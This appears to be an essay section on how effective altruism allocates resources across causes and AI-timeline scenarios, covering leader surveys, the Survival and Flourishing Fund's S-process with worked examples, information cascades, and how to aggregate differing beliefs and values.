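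A commenter on the forum version, *How are resources in EA allocated across issues*, pointed out another problem: the survey had counted 885 people as working on the movement and its methods, but many of them probably did so part-time. The commenter guessed that they amounted to about 450 full-time people, which would lower that column's share from 18% to 12%. Another commenter suggested forecasting how money and people will be divided in future, and a planner dividing work among scenarios needs such forecasts anyway.

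"Broad" longtermist work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, had the largest proportional gap. It received about 1% of resources, against an ideal of 9%. 80,000 Hours considered this the most pressing shortage, but saw it as a reason to explore the area rather than spend heavily on it. The ideal figure may be too high, because the leaders were asked about this category by name and people tend to give something to every option on a list. The comparison has ten categories, so an equal split would give each one 10%, which was also the median answer for broad longtermist work. An organiser could test for this effect by showing half of the respondents a list that merges the category with another.

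The count also leaves out donors who don't identify with effective altruism, including the Gates Foundation. A leader who thinks the rest of the world already covers global health well could reasonably want the movement to give it less.

Counting work by scenario would be even harder, because organisations rarely state when a project will be useful. It would be easier if they followed Cotton-Barratt's advice that most projects should be designed with one main scenario in mind. A community could then ask each organisation which scenario it is preparing for and how much of its work would still be useful in the others.

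80,000 Hours itself thought this kind of overview was useful, but that comparing specific opportunities was probably more important. It also thought individuals should choose a career based more on other things, such as how well the work suits them.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method it calls the S-process to compare specific opportunities. The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors on which grants to make. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, a page by the fund, credits the method to Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation" because, while the participants are still changing their minds, an app simulates how the money would flow.

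A small group of evaluators, called recommenders, reads the applications. For each one, a recommender draws a curve showing how the value of another dollar falls as the grant grows. In the 2021 version, three numbers defined the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. Recommenders could also value an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping money for later rounds.

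The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar. In the app, the recommenders then take turns assigning $1,000 to whichever application has the highest value on their own curves, given what it has already received from everyone. The recommenders meet several times to discuss their largest disagreements and adjust their curves, and the donor has the final say.

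This is the equal-marginal-return rule in practice, except that each recommender applies it to a separate share of the money. Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, noted that an application therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator.

This differs from averaging. Suppose six recommenders direct $100,000 each. One values the first dollar for a long shot at 10 units, with the value of each additional dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The other five think the project is worthless. All six value the first dollar for a safer project at 4 units, falling in the same way to zero at $1.2 million. The first recommender gives the long shot $100,000, because even the last dollar is worth 5 units to them. The others give the safer project $500,000. If the group averaged its curves instead, the long shot's first dollar would be worth only 1.7 units. The safer project's last dollar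 would be worth 2 units even if it received all $600,000, so the long shot would get nothing.

That protects unusual ideas, including work on scenarios that only one person takes seriously, but it also lets mistakes through. If each of six recommenders is equally likely to overrate a project, underrate it or judge it correctly, there is a 91% chance that at least one will overrate it. The discussions are the main safeguard, because the others can explain to the enthusiast why they disagree.

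Larks thought recommenders had less reason to be dishonest than under other systems. But a recommender who knows that a colleague will fund a project they both like still has a reason to pretend to be indifferent to it and save the money for a personal favourite.

Applicants have an incentive to ask for too much. Suppose a project's first dollar is worth 8 units, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the amount the organisation says it can use, and the money runs out when the best remaining use is worth 4. An organisation that says it can use up to $200,000 will get $100,000. If it persuades the recommenders that it could use $400,000, it will get $200,000. A recommender who notices the exaggeration can correct for it by making the curve fall faster at first.

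### The results for 2025 and 2026

The process has grown quickly. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records about $2 million for the round at the end of 2019 and about $20 million for the main round of 2024. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders took part in 2025 and that the fund recommended $34.33 million, more than the $10–20 million it had expected.

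That round also included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves averaged everyone's. It directed $3.58 million, and its choices differed from those of individual enthusiasts. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from one group of three recommenders and nothing from the synthetic one. The comparison is imperfect because money from enthusiasts lowers the value of further dollars to the same organisation, which may be why the synthetic recommender gave the institute nothing.

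The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. It expected to announce recommendations from its main round in September and from three themed rounds by the end of November.

The S-process divides money among organisations, so it spreads funding across scenarios without anyone stating a credence. A recommender who expects early AI places a higher value on projects suited to it. This avoids an argument about probabilities, but an outsider who sees a large grant can't tell whether the recommender thought early AI likely, thought the work would achieve a lot, or liked the staff. If recommenders also recorded the credence behind each of their largest valuations, others could correct the valuations when forecasts changed.

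### When many people share one source

Averaging cancels errors only if people make different ones. Suppose eight members of a group of ten put the chance of early AI at 80% because they all follow the same forecaster, while the other two each did their own analysis and arrived at 30%. The average is 70%. If the forecaster counts only once, the average of the three separate opinions is 47%. The right estimate may lie in between, since the eight may have checked the forecaster's reasoning and could have rejected it.

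Nobody can make this correction unless people say where their opinions come from. Cotton-Barratt asked people to give their real reasons, even unimpressive ones. His example was believing something because Carl Shulman, a researcher he considers very smart, wrote it in a blog post. Someone with that reason may be able to repeat Shulman's arguments, but saying that the belief rests on trust in him helps others more.

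A related danger is an information cascade, in which people speak in turn and follow earlier speakers instead of sharing their own evidence. Suppose each member studies whether early AI needs more people and has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. If the first two speakers both say no, the third will sensibly agree even if their own study pointed to yes, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the group learns nothing more. It has about a 16% chance of settling on the wrong answer, however many people join in. If 11 people voted in secret, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time, and with 101 people it would almost never be wrong.

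The remedy is to collect people's opinions before they hear anyone else's. *Community polls for the community* put questions from the leaders' forum to readers of the EA Forum and urged them to vote before looking at the leaders' answers. People can then discuss the results and vote again, which lets them learn from one another while preserving the first set of answers.

Published surveys of leaders can start a cascade too. Before the 2024 survey began, one of its funders warned that readers might defer to the results without asking whether they applied to their own situation. If members copy the leaders' figure of 27% for AI, a later survey of members that also finds about 27% adds no evidence that the figure is right.

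Deferring to others is often reasonable, since few people can study everything, but people still have to decide whom to trust. In the 2024 survey of members, those more inclined to defer to mainstream experts gave AI risk a lower priority. Two members can therefore both defer conscientiously and still disagree about how much priority AI risk deserves.

### Specialists and their own subjects

A survey that asks a community how to divide its work partly measures how the work is already divided. The people who know most about a scenario usually work on it, and they probably chose it because they thought it important. Suppose a fair observer would put 40% of the work on early AI, but specialists in early AI say 60% and specialists in late AI say 20%. If 20 people work on early AI and 80 on late AI, the average answer is 28%. If those numbers are reversed, the average is 52%. A community that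 followed the survey would therefore tend to preserve its past choices.

Averaging within each group first, then across the two groups, gives 40% in both cases. This works here because the two biases are the same size. It would give the wrong answer if one group were right, or if someone could gain influence by splitting a group in two. Another approach is to ask specialists only about what they know best, such as which projects on early AI are good and how quickly the good ones run out. People without a stake in the answer can then compare the scenarios. 80,000 Hours noted a similar problem with the 2020 survey it used, because many of those present worked for longtermist organisations.

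Some disagreement arises because people use the same words differently. Forecasters, for example, mean different events by the arrival of AI. In the 2024 leaders' survey, the question about broad areas referred to "resources", while the question about specific causes referred to "financial resources". The difference could matter a great deal, since global health had 44% of the movement's money in 2019 but only 6% of its most engaged people. Before averaging answers, a community can ask two or three members to explain the question in their own words.

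### When people want different things

All these methods assume that the question has a right answer and that people's opinions are evidence about it. That is true of when AI will arrive, but much less clear for questions such as how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's. If one member gives animals half the weight of humans and another gives them none, a quarter is a compromise, but neither member has a reason to think it more accurate than their own view.

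A group can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values by asking its members to redo their calculations with the same credences and leverage. Suppose two members first want 60% and 20% of the work to go to early AI, and then 45% and 35% after redoing the calculation. Three quarters of the original gap came from disagreement about facts, which more discussion or better evidence could resolve. The remaining ten points reflect differences in what they care about.

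Disputes that sound moral are often largely factual. In the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd said he thought longtermists mostly agreed that there should be a portfolio but disagreed about the shares. He explained that they differ on whether the most influential moments will come in the next few decades, and on whether anyone can tell what those moments will be. Both questions are factual, so pooling estimates can help. Even priorities about animals depend partly on facts. In the 2024 survey of members, belief that insects are sentient was strongly associated with giving animal welfare a high priority.

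If members' values still differ after this, the community needs a fair way to combine them. Unlike probabilities, values have no common unit, so in a simple average a member who scores projects out of 100 would outvote one who scores them out of 10. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore weighted its synthetic recommender so that every recommender had equal influence. Equal influence is a decision about fairness, and a community could instead give more weight to members who contribute more money or represent more people.

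In bargaining, each side starts from what it could do alone. If one group has 80 units of work, another has 20, and sharing offices and research would save them 20 units in total, they might split the gain equally and end up with the equivalent of 90 and 30. Neither has to accept the other's values, and the larger group keeps its advantage. Groups can also trade across scenarios. A group that cares mainly about early AI could share its government contacts with one that cares mainly about late AI, in return for help with recruiting.

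Separate budgets are simpler and need less trust, because each group spends its own share as it thinks best. The fund tried something like this in 2025, when it supplemented its main group of recommenders with a Freedom Track, for preventing concentrations of authority, and a Fairness Track, for using AI to empower people who lack power. It expected each track to direct $2–4 million, but the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track's only $1.8 million. Recommenders could support applications from any track, and the donor could adjust how much each recommender directed, so the tracks were more like separate panels of judges than separate budgets. To protect a minority's values, a community has to fix the minority's share in advance and keep to it.

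Groups that budget separately waste effort when they work against each other. If one group spends ten units of effort campaigning for a pause in AI development and another spends ten campaigning against it, the campaigns may cancel out. Both groups would do better to stop campaigning and spend the twenty units on something they both value, such as monitoring what AI systems can do. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.
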